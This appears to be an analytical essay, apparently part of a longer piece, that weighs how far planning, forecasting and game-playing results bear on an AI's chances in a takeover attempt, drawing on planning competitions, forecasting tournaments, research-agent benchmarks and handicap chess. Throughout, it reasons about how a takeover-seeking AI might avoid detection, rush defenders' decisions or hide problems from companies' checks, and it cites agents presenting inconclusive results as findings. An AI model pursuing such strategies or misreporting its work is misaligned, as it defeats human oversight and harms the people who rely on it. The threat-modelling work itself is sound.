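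To save time, the same team tried considering only actions that began the best plan in at least one imagined future, but they pointed out that this could reintroduce the original mistake. For example, a planner might have one safe action that takes two steps and ten risky actions that each take one step and have an even chance of being fatal. All ten risky actions fail in only one future out of 1,024. In every other future, the shortest successful plan starts with a risky action, so the planner may never consider the safe one.

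### The ceiling on success

In the roof example, a perfect planner always survives because it can avoid the dead end. But Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions can fail and the planner eventually runs out of alternatives, or when it has a limited budget. The natural objective is then to maximize the probability of reaching the goal.

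The calculation works backwards from the end. Let V be the best achievable chance of reaching the goal from a given state. V is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end. For any other state,

V(state) = the largest value, over all available actions, of the sum of P(next state) × V(next state)

On the roof, climbing gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and calling for help gives 1, so V is 1. If nobody were within earshot, V would be 0.6. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state where V is 0, and notes that 1 − V is the smallest possible chance of reaching one. Better planning can raise a planner's chance of success toward V, but not above it.

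Younes and colleagues worked out this ceiling for several of the 2004 problems. In Towers of Hanoise, a noisy version of a puzzle in which disks move between pegs, the planner can drop a disk and lose it forever. In Exploding Blocksworld, putting down a block may destroy whatever is underneath.

| Problem | Best possible chance | FF-Replan, 2004 version | FF-Replan, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
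| Tireworld, no phone | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 0.62 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

FF-Replan falls short of the best achievable success rate because it runs into avoidable dead ends. In Tireworld, the direct route has nine stretches, each with a 0.85 chance of no flat, so the chance of completing them all without one is 0.85^9, or about 0.23. The best policy takes a longer route past several spares, which raises the chance of arriving to 0.57 even though the car gets more flats.

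Even the best plan can't guarantee success, because some dead ends are unavoidable. The car starts without a spare, and the nearest one is three stretches away. A flat on either of the first two stretches leaves the car stranded, which happens about 28% of the time. Better planning can't reduce that figure, though starting with a spare could.

Achieving the ceiling is also harder than calculating it for one small problem. No other planner in the 2004 competition completed Exploding Blocksworld even once, so FF-Replan's poor score was the best. A planner may also deliberately accept a chance of success below the ceiling if it has other goals. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who realizes on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost guarantee arriving on time, but a sensible person would risk missing a connection on an ordinary flight. Climbers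 planning an ascent of Everest would put survival first. An AI attempting a takeover might choose a plan with a lower chance of success if it were in a hurry.

### How much risk could an AI plan away?

These results support part of the pessimist's first reply, that a far better planner would not depend on every step going right. Even a crude program can recover from many setbacks, and programs that look ahead can also avoid many fatal failures. Planners from twenty years ago could already do more than follow a fixed list of actions, so a skeptic who imagines an AI limited to such a list is underestimating even those older programs.

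Better planning can also turn an apparent dead end into a setback. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes a dead end for one policy from a state in which every policy would fail. A flat tire is a dead end for a driver who only knows how to follow a set route, but not for one who has a spare and can fit it. When a skeptic says that some failure would finish an AI, the pessimist can ask whether it would finish every AI in that position or only one that hadn't prepared.

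But the skeptic's multiplication still applies to whatever risk remains. Suppose each step in a plan has a 5% chance of ending the attempt, and careful planning can cut that to 1%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten rises from 60% to 90%. The chance of completing a hundred rises from less than 1% to 37%, so the AI is still more likely to fail than succeed.

In the coup from the first section, whether the plotters can avoid a dead end depends on their alternatives. They can avoid approaching a colonel who might inform on them if they can manage without his regiment. If his regiment guards the palace and nobody else can let them in, they have to take the risk or give up. An AI faces the same choice when it needs something that only a suspicious person or institution can provide.

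The planning results concern how well a planner can choose among actions it already knows, with given odds of success. A pessimist can reasonably object that a highly capable AI might find actions that nobody had listed, or carry out each step better, and so raise the ceiling on its chance of success. The results neither support nor refute that possibility.

Planning also offers less protection against dangers that the planner cannot foresee. Cassandra's contingent plans work only if the program has a complete list of what might go wrong and how each problem could turn out. A replanner needs no such list, because it can start again from any state it reaches. An AI could therefore recover from an unforeseen setback by replanning, but neither method would help if the setback were fatal. The AI might reduce this danger by preferring actions that it could later undo, though some steps in a takeover,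 such as an open attack, could not be undone.

Even a successful step can be a mistake. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) examines planners that divide a large problem into intermediate goals and achieve them one at a time. This can make planning exponentially faster, but a planner may reach an early goal in a way that makes the final one impossible. For example, the plotters might win over one regiment by promising it control of the army, which would give every other regiment a reason to defend the president. An AI that counted its gains without checking what they ruled out could make the same kind of error.

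### Known rules and no opponent

The competition gave planners the possible results of each action and their exact probabilities. An AI planning a takeover would have to estimate those probabilities, often for events that had never happened before, so a plan that was optimal according to its estimates might work poorly in reality.

The planners could also see the true state of the world after every action, which real robots often can't. *POrTAL* (Conway, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to bring a cup to the kitchen. The cup is probably on a desk, but there is a 20% chance it is already near the kitchen. With FF-Replan, the robot generally goes to the desk first and comes back if the cup isn't there. A planner that considered both possibilities would have the robot check the kitchen table on the way.

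Replanning also depends on recognizing that something has gone wrong. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) deals with robots that use an AI model to interpret camera images. The model's interpretation can change sharply from one image to the next, so a robot that replanned after every mismatch might spend most of its time replanning. The proposed system replans only when the plan has become improbable, the next action looks unsafe, or the plan has no steps left. An AI that waited too long to recognize a real problem could miss its chance to recover.

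Replanning also takes time. The competition world stood still while the planners were thinking, but Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, tested planners among moving obstacles and found that those relying on replanning often failed on difficult problems. Their alternative works out the best route for every possible starting time in advance, so the planner only has to look it up, but it assumes complete knowledge of how all the obstacles will move. Replanning delays would hurt a fast-thinking AI less than a slow robot, provided the AI also learned quickly enough that the situation had changed.

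The number of retries may also be limited, which the basic retry model doesn't account for. Steinmetz and colleagues include simulated tests of computer networks in which an attacker can try each method only once, because repeating it on an unchanged network would give the same result. Each failure therefore uses up an option, even when nobody notices the attempt.

The most important difference from a takeover is that none of these planners faced an opponent. Blocks didn't become more slippery, or flat tires more common, in response to a program's plans. People who discovered a takeover attempt could close the routes the AI was most likely to try next, so a setback that looked recoverable when the AI made its plan might be a dead end by the time it tried to recover.

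## Does superior intelligence help much in an unpredictable world?

An AI attempting a takeover, unlike the planning programs in the previous section, would have to estimate how likely its actions were to succeed. Some skeptics doubt that even an AI far more intelligent than people could do this much better than they do. If the skeptics are right, the gap in ability between the AI and people, which pessimists rely on, would matter less the further ahead the AI had to plan.

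### Why skill might matter less over long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people in programming, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. They doubted that it would gain a comparable advantage in long-term strategy.

Barak and Edelman start with weather forecasting. Powerful computers and good data greatly improve a forecast for tomorrow, but for a day several months away, the most elaborate model does little better than the average for the time of year. They expect the same pattern in economics and politics, where errors grow the further ahead people forecast, until everyone has to fall back on simple rules of thumb. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on a "Goldilocks zone" of questions that are neither so easy that a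 rule of thumb will do nor so hard that effort is wasted.

They looked for a similar pattern in human careers. On Swedish army entrance tests, men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of large companies 0.85, and mayors 0.6. The executives had lower scores than the doctors even though they earned three times as much. The argument is that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

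This is weak evidence about AI. In the same data, executives of large companies scored higher than executives of small ones, so ability may help even in long-term jobs. The scores also cover only the human range, so they can't show what a mind far outside it could do.

Critics of the forecasting argument replied that much of what matters in a struggle for power does not just fluctuate around an average, as weather does. Wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so an early lead need not disappear. Suppose two investors start with the same sum, and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 20%. The second is 9% richer after one year and almost six times as rich after twenty, although neither had to foresee anything about the twentieth year.

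A defender of Barak and Edelman can answer that long-run growth is the predictable part of the future, and that a simple rule captures it about as well as a complicated one. That answer works well for forecasting growth. It is less convincing when two sides are competing to grow faster, because a small advantage in many short-term decisions can add up, provided the side that decides better keeps its advantage and nobody confiscates its gains.

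### Would the defenders have equally good tools?

Barak and Edelman also argue that by the time an AI could attempt a takeover, its human opponents would have powerful AI tools of their own. Some of these tools would have only short-term goals, such as winning a chess game or writing software to a specification. People can judge a bridge design before building it, but they can't judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has followed it.

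A takeover is a long-term goal, and an AI pursuing it would have to overpower people equipped with short-term AI, who would be far more capable than people are today. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. If intelligence adds little to long-term strategy and both companies have equally good engineers, the all-AI company has no decisive lead.

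They also expected long-term AIs to be harder to train. An AI that learns by trial and error and gets a reward only at the end of a task learns very little from attempts that fail partway. The share of attempts that reach the end also falls exponentially as tasks get longer. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could go back to an earlier position and try another move, but an AI acting in the real world usually can't. This problem has turned out to be less severe than it looked in 2022, since AI agents now complete much longer tasks, at least where a computer can check the result.

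Short-term tools would help the defenders only if people could tell the tools what to do. Computer security is a promising case because engineers already catalog and rank software flaws, and can check whether a fix works. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write software that is mathematically proven to be secure. But a proof covers only what its writers thought to include, and an attacker might exploit a fault in the hardware instead. Outside computing, defenders may struggle even to define what they want to prevent.

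An AI might also be dangerous without any special talent for long-term strategy. Suppose companies employ many AIs that are superhuman at short tasks but only as good as people at planning years ahead. If the companies reward good results, some of the AIs may learn to hide problems from the companies' checks. A company that discovers this can train its AIs not to use the tricks it has found, but the training may not remove the others. An AI with ordinary strategic ability could then use its superhuman short-term skills to keep people from noticing and correcting it.

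On this reply, Barak and Edelman are mostly right about intelligence and strategy, but people would still not be safe. Its weak point is the assumption that the companies would fail to react. A business loses money when an employee falsifies reports, so it has good reason to investigate long before anyone suspects a takeover. How well this protects everyone else depends on whether the business itself pays for most of the damage.

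### Prediction and control

Chaos limits how far ahead any intelligence can forecast, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about twenty. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after roughly ten days. Some of the uncertainty comes from the behavior of atoms, so no amount of intelligence could remove it.

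Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically too, although nobody knows how much this affects the whole brain. If this chaos makes some human decisions unpredictable, even a superintelligence might be unable to manipulate a particular person precisely over a long period.

But controlling a chaotic system can be much easier than predicting it. Suppose an object's distance from its intended path doubles every day, and an operator can measure its position to within a millimeter. If the operator measures once and then only predicts, the prediction may be off by about a kilometer after twenty days. Measuring every day and pushing the object back towards the path keeps it within about two millimeters. An AI that could keep watching and adjusting would not need an accurate forecast of the distant future.

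An AI could also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable facts. A farmer who doesn't know when it will rain can build a reservoir. If each of twenty officers has an independent 20% chance of joining a plot, the chance that at least one will join is about 99%, even though nobody can predict which. But each officer who hears about the plot might report it, as with the colonels in the first section.

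Controlling a system also requires staying in contact with it and being able to influence it strongly enough. People can resist, or make themselves harder to predict by choosing at random, as a guard does by rolling dice to decide when to patrol. An AI trying to stay hidden would run some risk of being noticed if it kept intervening in its supervisors' decisions.

### AI forecasters against professionals

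Forecasting tournaments give some indication of how much it is possible to improve on the best human predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots finished 20 points per question behind the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they were only 0.26 points behind by summer 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

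De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar tie on its own test in July. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

A tie between the bots and the professionals is compatible with both sides' views. AI may go on to surpass people, or both may already be close to the limit of what anyone could predict. If the bots become much better forecasters than the professionals over the next year or two, the professionals cannot have been near that limit.

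The results are also a poor test of how the advantage changes as the forecasting period gets longer. Metaculus had scored the summer questions by the start of December, so they can't have covered more than a few months, and the overall average doesn't separate shorter forecasts from longer ones. Barak and Edelman's argument is mainly about plans that take years, and today's models are too new for anyone to have tested them on forecasts that long.

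Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, which is almost sixteen doublings. This illustrates how an AI could accumulate money from many short-term predictions without forecasting far ahead. It doesn't show how often such an AI succeeds, because founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to mention it.

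### Learning by trial and error

Some skeptics argue that any plan for conquering the world would include steps that no AI could work out in advance. Calculating the behavior of a few atoms exactly can require more computer memory than there are atoms in the universe. Scientists therefore use approximations and have to test their accuracy in the laboratory. In other cases the necessary information is missing. A film of a falling apple doesn't show that apples attract each other, however long a superintelligence studies it.

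An AI that needed a new technology would therefore have to experiment. This would take time, could go wrong through bad luck, and would give people something to notice.

Pessimists mostly accept that some experiments would be necessary, but they think a rough answer is often enough. A demolition crew can bring down a chimney without calculating where each brick will land. Pessimists also doubt that a delay of a few months would help people who weren't watching for trouble.

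A failed experiment is only a setback unless it exposes the AI, so the risk of detection depends on how many experiments the AI needs and how likely each is to expose it. If each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, an AI that needs 200 experiments has a 37% chance of finishing undetected, while one that can learn the same thing from 87 has a 65% chance.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models learn from experiments in AI research. They created eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. On each problem, the model being tested proposed an experiment, a second AI coded and ran it, and the tested model read the results and decided what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked on the problems through the same second AI, with the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at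 each problem as the standard for judging the models.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every fifteen months throughout.

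The figures of 200 and 87 experiments above have the same ratio, 2.3 to 1, so they show how much an advantage of this size could matter. But computing time is not the same as the number of experiments, and the problems favored AI because the models could get a quick and reliable score for each solution they tried. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient. With so few problems, this might have been chance, and the experts it was compared with could still see their scores.

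The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI that mistook luck for progress during a takeover attempt might rely on a method that would fail the next time.

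None of the 540 AI solutions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human solutions. The test therefore shows that AI can learn faster than experts by combining and adjusting known methods, which might be enough for many steps in a takeover. It leaves open how well AI would do at a step that required a new idea.

Jaffe and Sherburn came close to measuring a limit on prediction. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much the scores varied by chance, which no model could have predicted. Models have now closed about half the gap between guessing that the next score will equal the last one and making the best possible prediction. Chance therefore limits how much intelligence can help with this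 narrow task, but AI is still well below that limit.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Most of AI's recent progress has come on problems where a computer can quickly tell whether an answer is right. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these problems and its performance on open-ended ones. The steps of a takeover differ in the same way. An AI would know almost at once whether it had earned money, but it might take months to learn whether an ally was loyal.

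Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented inconclusive results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out the flaws, the agents added caveats but kept the same approach.

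Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But when the researchers repeated one of the projects with a different model and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Newer models have also struggled. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on open scientific problems drawn from 15 papers. It reports that the agents met many of the individual requirements, but almost every submission scored zero when judged strictly as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests for its researchers to use. Its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

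These results support the skeptic's view of current AI, but they are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. People already do this kind of research successfully, so the agents' failures can't be due to a limit that applies to every possible planner, as the limit on weather forecasts does.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organizations to determine how quickly AI affects society. AI may discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators changed them. An AI seeking power would face similar delays wherever it needed an institution's approval. But the same delays could keep defenders from adopting the protective tools that Barak and Edelman count on.

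### What no planner could be sure of

A better planner can remove uncertainty caused by poor reasoning or overlooked evidence, but it can't deduce facts that the evidence doesn't contain. For example, an AI preparing a takeover might be unable to tell whether an investigator had quietly become suspicious. It could look for signs, but a careful investigator would leave few, and the search might attract attention.

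Individual decisions would also remain uncertain when the AI could neither repeat the request nor ask someone else. The AI might use data about thousands of officials to predict how most would respond to an order, but not what one official would do in an unprecedented crisis. New technology is similarly uncertain the first time anyone uses it outside a laboratory. Tests can reduce the risk, but real conditions may differ in ways nobody thought to test.

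These unknowns are most dangerous for the AI in an open attack, because it can't rehearse the whole world's response.

If superior intelligence helps most over short horizons, as Barak and Edelman argue, an AI would do best to make the hostile part of its plan as short as possible, leaving little time for errors to grow or for people to respond. This is awkward for skeptics. But acting quickly would not reveal hidden facts, so the AI would still have to commit itself without knowing, for example, whether the defenders had a backup that appeared in none of its data.

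## What do superhuman game players show about recovering from a bad position?

The planning programs described earlier recovered from flat tires and dropped blocks, but nobody was trying to make them fail. Board games add an opponent, and in chess, Go and several other games the best programs are now far stronger than any person. A handicap game tests whether that strength can make up for a setback. The stronger player gives up one or more pieces before the first move, which chess players call giving odds, so it starts in a position it should lose.

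Whether a program can recover from a bad position depends on its opponent. A chess program without its queen has no chance against someone who never makes a mistake, but it may have a good chance against an ordinary person. The results of handicap games therefore depend on human error as well as the program's skill.

### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes a series of games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point. titotal's rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3549, which implies one chance in 1.3 million of beating it in an even game.

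When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it played without two bishops, titotal won about half. When it played without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. With only a knight missing, Stockfish won every time.

To win, titotal tried not to leave pieces undefended and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal began the queen games with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make it 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps. The extra rook helped less because rooks start in the corner and usually come into play late, by which time Stockfish had often won back most of the difference. People fighting an AI might also have large resources that they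 couldn't use in time.

titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face the world's armies while still relying on humans for electricity and computers. titotal accepted that chess can't show how large the imbalance would have to be, and that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favor the more intelligent side.

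Extra material is also worth more to a stronger player. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many handicap games with students. Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player just below grandmaster level, about 600 to a good club player, and perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by accident. Humanity's advantage in resources might likewise be worth little if governments used it badly.

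Critics objected that the experiment was unfair to Stockfish. Its developers built it for ordinary chess, in which a strong player almost never loses a queen in the opening. It also chooses moves assuming that the opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't deliberately set traps that only a weak player would fall into. titotal had similarly suggested that a grandmaster might do better by choosing positions an amateur would find difficult. An AI planning a takeover could prepare for setbacks, so a better test would use a program trained to play from a disadvantage.

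### Engines that practice with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero is a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its volunteer developers first improved its handicap play with a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume a weaker opponent. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they later trained neural networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger than contempt alone.

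Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an early success in which a network fine-tuned for handicap games started without a knight and beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2 in an unofficial online match. Komodo, an older engine, had won only 3 games and lost 10 with the same handicap in three matches against grandmasters.

Kaufman (2025), who helps run the Leela project, reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played 16 fast games against Leela with an extra knight and won only the first. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura later played a match with an extra rook, expecting the larger advantage to make more of a difference, but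 lost that too, by 9.5 to 4.5.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the most careful test, held in November 2025. Strong players at a chess club played slow games against Leela, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. There was prize money, the organizers guarded against cheating, and most people used a physical board. Leela played quickly on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once.

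| Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Time for each player | Wins | Draws | Losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 13 | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 | 75% |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 | 71% |

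The Jerusalem players were strong by ordinary standards. Many were probably better than their ratings suggested, since 12 of the 17 who received an extra rook were between 12 and 23 years old. The Leela team estimated from these games that, in slow chess, a rook is a fair handicap for a player rated about 2400 and a knight is fair for one rated about 2600.

In early 2026, the Leela Chess Zero team offered $300 to the first titled player who could score more than half the points over 30 fast games with a queen against Leela's knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the team gave the humans an extra second per move. Several grandmasters then tried and failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, succeeded. He won 20 to 14 after trailing on the first day. The runner-up lost 25 to 32.

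With an extra queen, titotal, who is rated about 1100, beat the chess program Stockfish nine times out of ten. Leela's team estimates that a person with the same advantage in blitz needs to be almost an international master, the title below grandmaster, just to break even against Leela. The faster pace explains part of this gap of more than 1,000 rating points. But Leela is no stronger than Stockfish in ordinary chess, so much of the rest must come from its preparation for games it starts at a disadvantage. Testing an unprepared program can therefore badly underestimate how well a prepared one would recover.

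Preparation greatly increased the disadvantage that Leela could overcome, but titotal was right that there is a limit. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one person who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela when it was missing both bishops and both knights. It took about 40 minutes and nine earlier attempts, one of which ended in stalemate. Once most of the remaining pieces were gone, Leela had so few possible moves that this beginner could check each one for danger.

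### Planning for an opponent who makes mistakes

Leela recovers by steering the game towards positions in which people go wrong. The planning section defined V as a planner's best achievable chance of reaching its goal from a given state. With an opponent, V also depends on how the opponent will reply. If the opponent is perfect,

V(position) = the largest value, over the program's moves, of the smallest V that any reply allows

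If the opponent makes mistakes, the program should average over the replies that this opponent might choose:

V(position) = the largest value, over the program's moves, of the sum of P(reply) × V(position after that reply)

Suppose Leela has two moves in a lost position. A quiet move gives it a 10% chance of surviving against a typical person. A trap loses immediately to one precise reply, but four people in five miss that reply and lose. The first formula values both moves at zero, because a perfect opponent would beat either one. The second values the quiet move at 0.1 and the trap at 0.8.

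Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, shows that a longer search can make the chess engine Leela discard traps that a real opponent might have fallen for. Leela normally explores a tree of possible continuations, and the longer it searches, the more weight it gives to the opponent's best replies. A short search still assumes the opponent will make some human-like mistakes, but a longer one finds the flaw in each trap, so Leela rejects it.

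Joshi's method limits the opponent's foresight without limiting Leela's. The program explores each of the opponent's decisions a fixed number of times and records how often it tried each reply. It then picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, while still searching for its own best moves as usual. Joshi compared the two methods in games that Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent.

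| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made Leela worse at recovering, because the search assumed more foresight than the opponent had. More computation kept helping when Leela used search-contempt. Joshi tested this against a fixed opponent rather than a person, but Leela's handicap bots also gained about 150 rating points against people online after adopting the method, enough to raise an expected score of 50% to 70%.

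Leela also learned from networks that imitate human play, according to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. These networks imitate people in general, and the post suggests that Leela could improve further by studying a particular opponent's past games. The author describes facing Leela as "like playing chess while tired".

Leela avoids exchanges and often aims for closed positions, in which blocked pawns make it hard for the opponent to use an extra piece. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. In Jerusalem, it won through complications that a master can usually solve with enough time, and the people who beat it found ways to simplify the game.

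According to Leela Chess Zero, nobody beat Leela in Jerusalem with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Accuracy here compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, and then usually won through smaller mistakes.

This reverses the skeptic's argument about long plans, because the side that is ahead needs the long run of successes. If a player has a 2% chance of a serious mistake on each move, the chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 24%. If exchanges shorten the game to 30 moves, that chance rises to 55%. The real odds vary from move to move, and a player who is far enough ahead can survive a mistake. But a government trying to contain an AI would face a similar problem if it had to keep making good decisions for years and a single bad one would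 be enough for the AI to succeed.

The chess results also suggest two ways for defenders to do better. They could reduce the number of decisions they have to get right, as titotal did by exchanging pieces, or get help from a machine that makes fewer mistakes. The organizers of the Leela challenge refused the prize to anyone suspected of consulting an engine, since a strong engine with an extra queen would win easily. An AI's chance of recovery would therefore depend partly on whether people had AI advisers they could trust.

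A defender may not need to win. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually allow the position to repeat while it was still far behind. A draw didn't earn the prize, but the equivalent might be enough for people who only wanted to prevent a takeover. The AI could try again, though, unless they removed it.

### Time to think and the choice of opponents

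People do much better against Leela when they have longer to think. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated about 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. That drop of about 600 points is larger than the 500 or so that the team would expect from the same change of pace in ordinary chess. Leela moved quickly in both, so the extra time helped only the humans. Kaufman thought that Nakamura, with an extra knight, would be about even with Leela if he had ten minutes plus five seconds per move instead of three minutes plus two seconds.

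An AI trying to recover from a setback would therefore benefit from forcing people to decide quickly, and defenders would benefit from being able to stop everything while they think. Players can't change the time limits in a game with a chess clock. In a real conflict, people might be able to disconnect a system for a week, or they might have only minutes to respond to an attack.

Results from casual online games probably exaggerate Leela's ability. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that people who start winning consistently tend to stop or accept a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing often stay to try again. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, and some may resign early because the games are unrated and they can always play again. The author guesses that these effects raise Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems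 and Leela still scored 71%, although 31 games are too few for a precise estimate.

### Hidden pieces and hidden armies

An AI attempting a takeover would have to guess much of what its opponents knew and intended. In this respect, Stratego is a closer match than chess, where both players can see the whole board. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights.

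*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that cost less than $8,000 to train. Before each move, it guesses the identities of the hidden pieces many times, plays the game forward from each guess, and compares the average results. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to anything he found.

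People who played Ataraxos said that when it was behind, it fought harder than humans do, stalling and harassing its opponent in ways some considered rude. They also said it was unusually good at turning bad positions into wins or draws. These firsthand accounts don't establish how often it recovered. Sokota and colleagues chart the program's estimated chances through all 20 games against Niemeijer but don't count its comebacks.

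They also found that planning can make a program worse when the program relies too heavily on its model of the opponent. Ataraxos normally has a penalty that keeps its choices close to those it learned in training. With the penalty, looking ahead raised its rating from 2095 to 2218. Removing the penalty made looking ahead lower the rating to 1733, because the program adapted too closely to the quirks of its simulated opponent. Leela gained from predicting mistakes because people do make the mistakes it predicts. An AI with an inaccurate model of its human opponents might do worse by planning carefully than by acting as it learned to in training.

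Generals.io, an online strategy game, adds time pressure. Players have half a second per turn to move armies across a map that hides most of the enemy's territory, and the goal is to capture the enemy's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that their agent beat the two highest-rated humans, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

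Territory produces more troops, so a small early mistake can decide the game. That should make comebacks difficult, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent won after falling behind. The agent's record is evidence of general strength, and it may have won some games by keeping an early lead.

The agent lost about a quarter of its games against the first of these opponents, even though it was clearly the better player. Those losses make little difference in a long series, but an AI with the same odds in a contest it could fight only once would have about a one in four chance of losing everything.

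### How a superhuman program can lose

Game-playing programs that are far better than people can still have weaknesses that a much worse player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their program, which human amateurs could beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be superhuman.

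The attacking program lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture, when it could no longer recover. Its skill at choosing moves did not help earlier because it was misjudging the position.

More computation helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. When it examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

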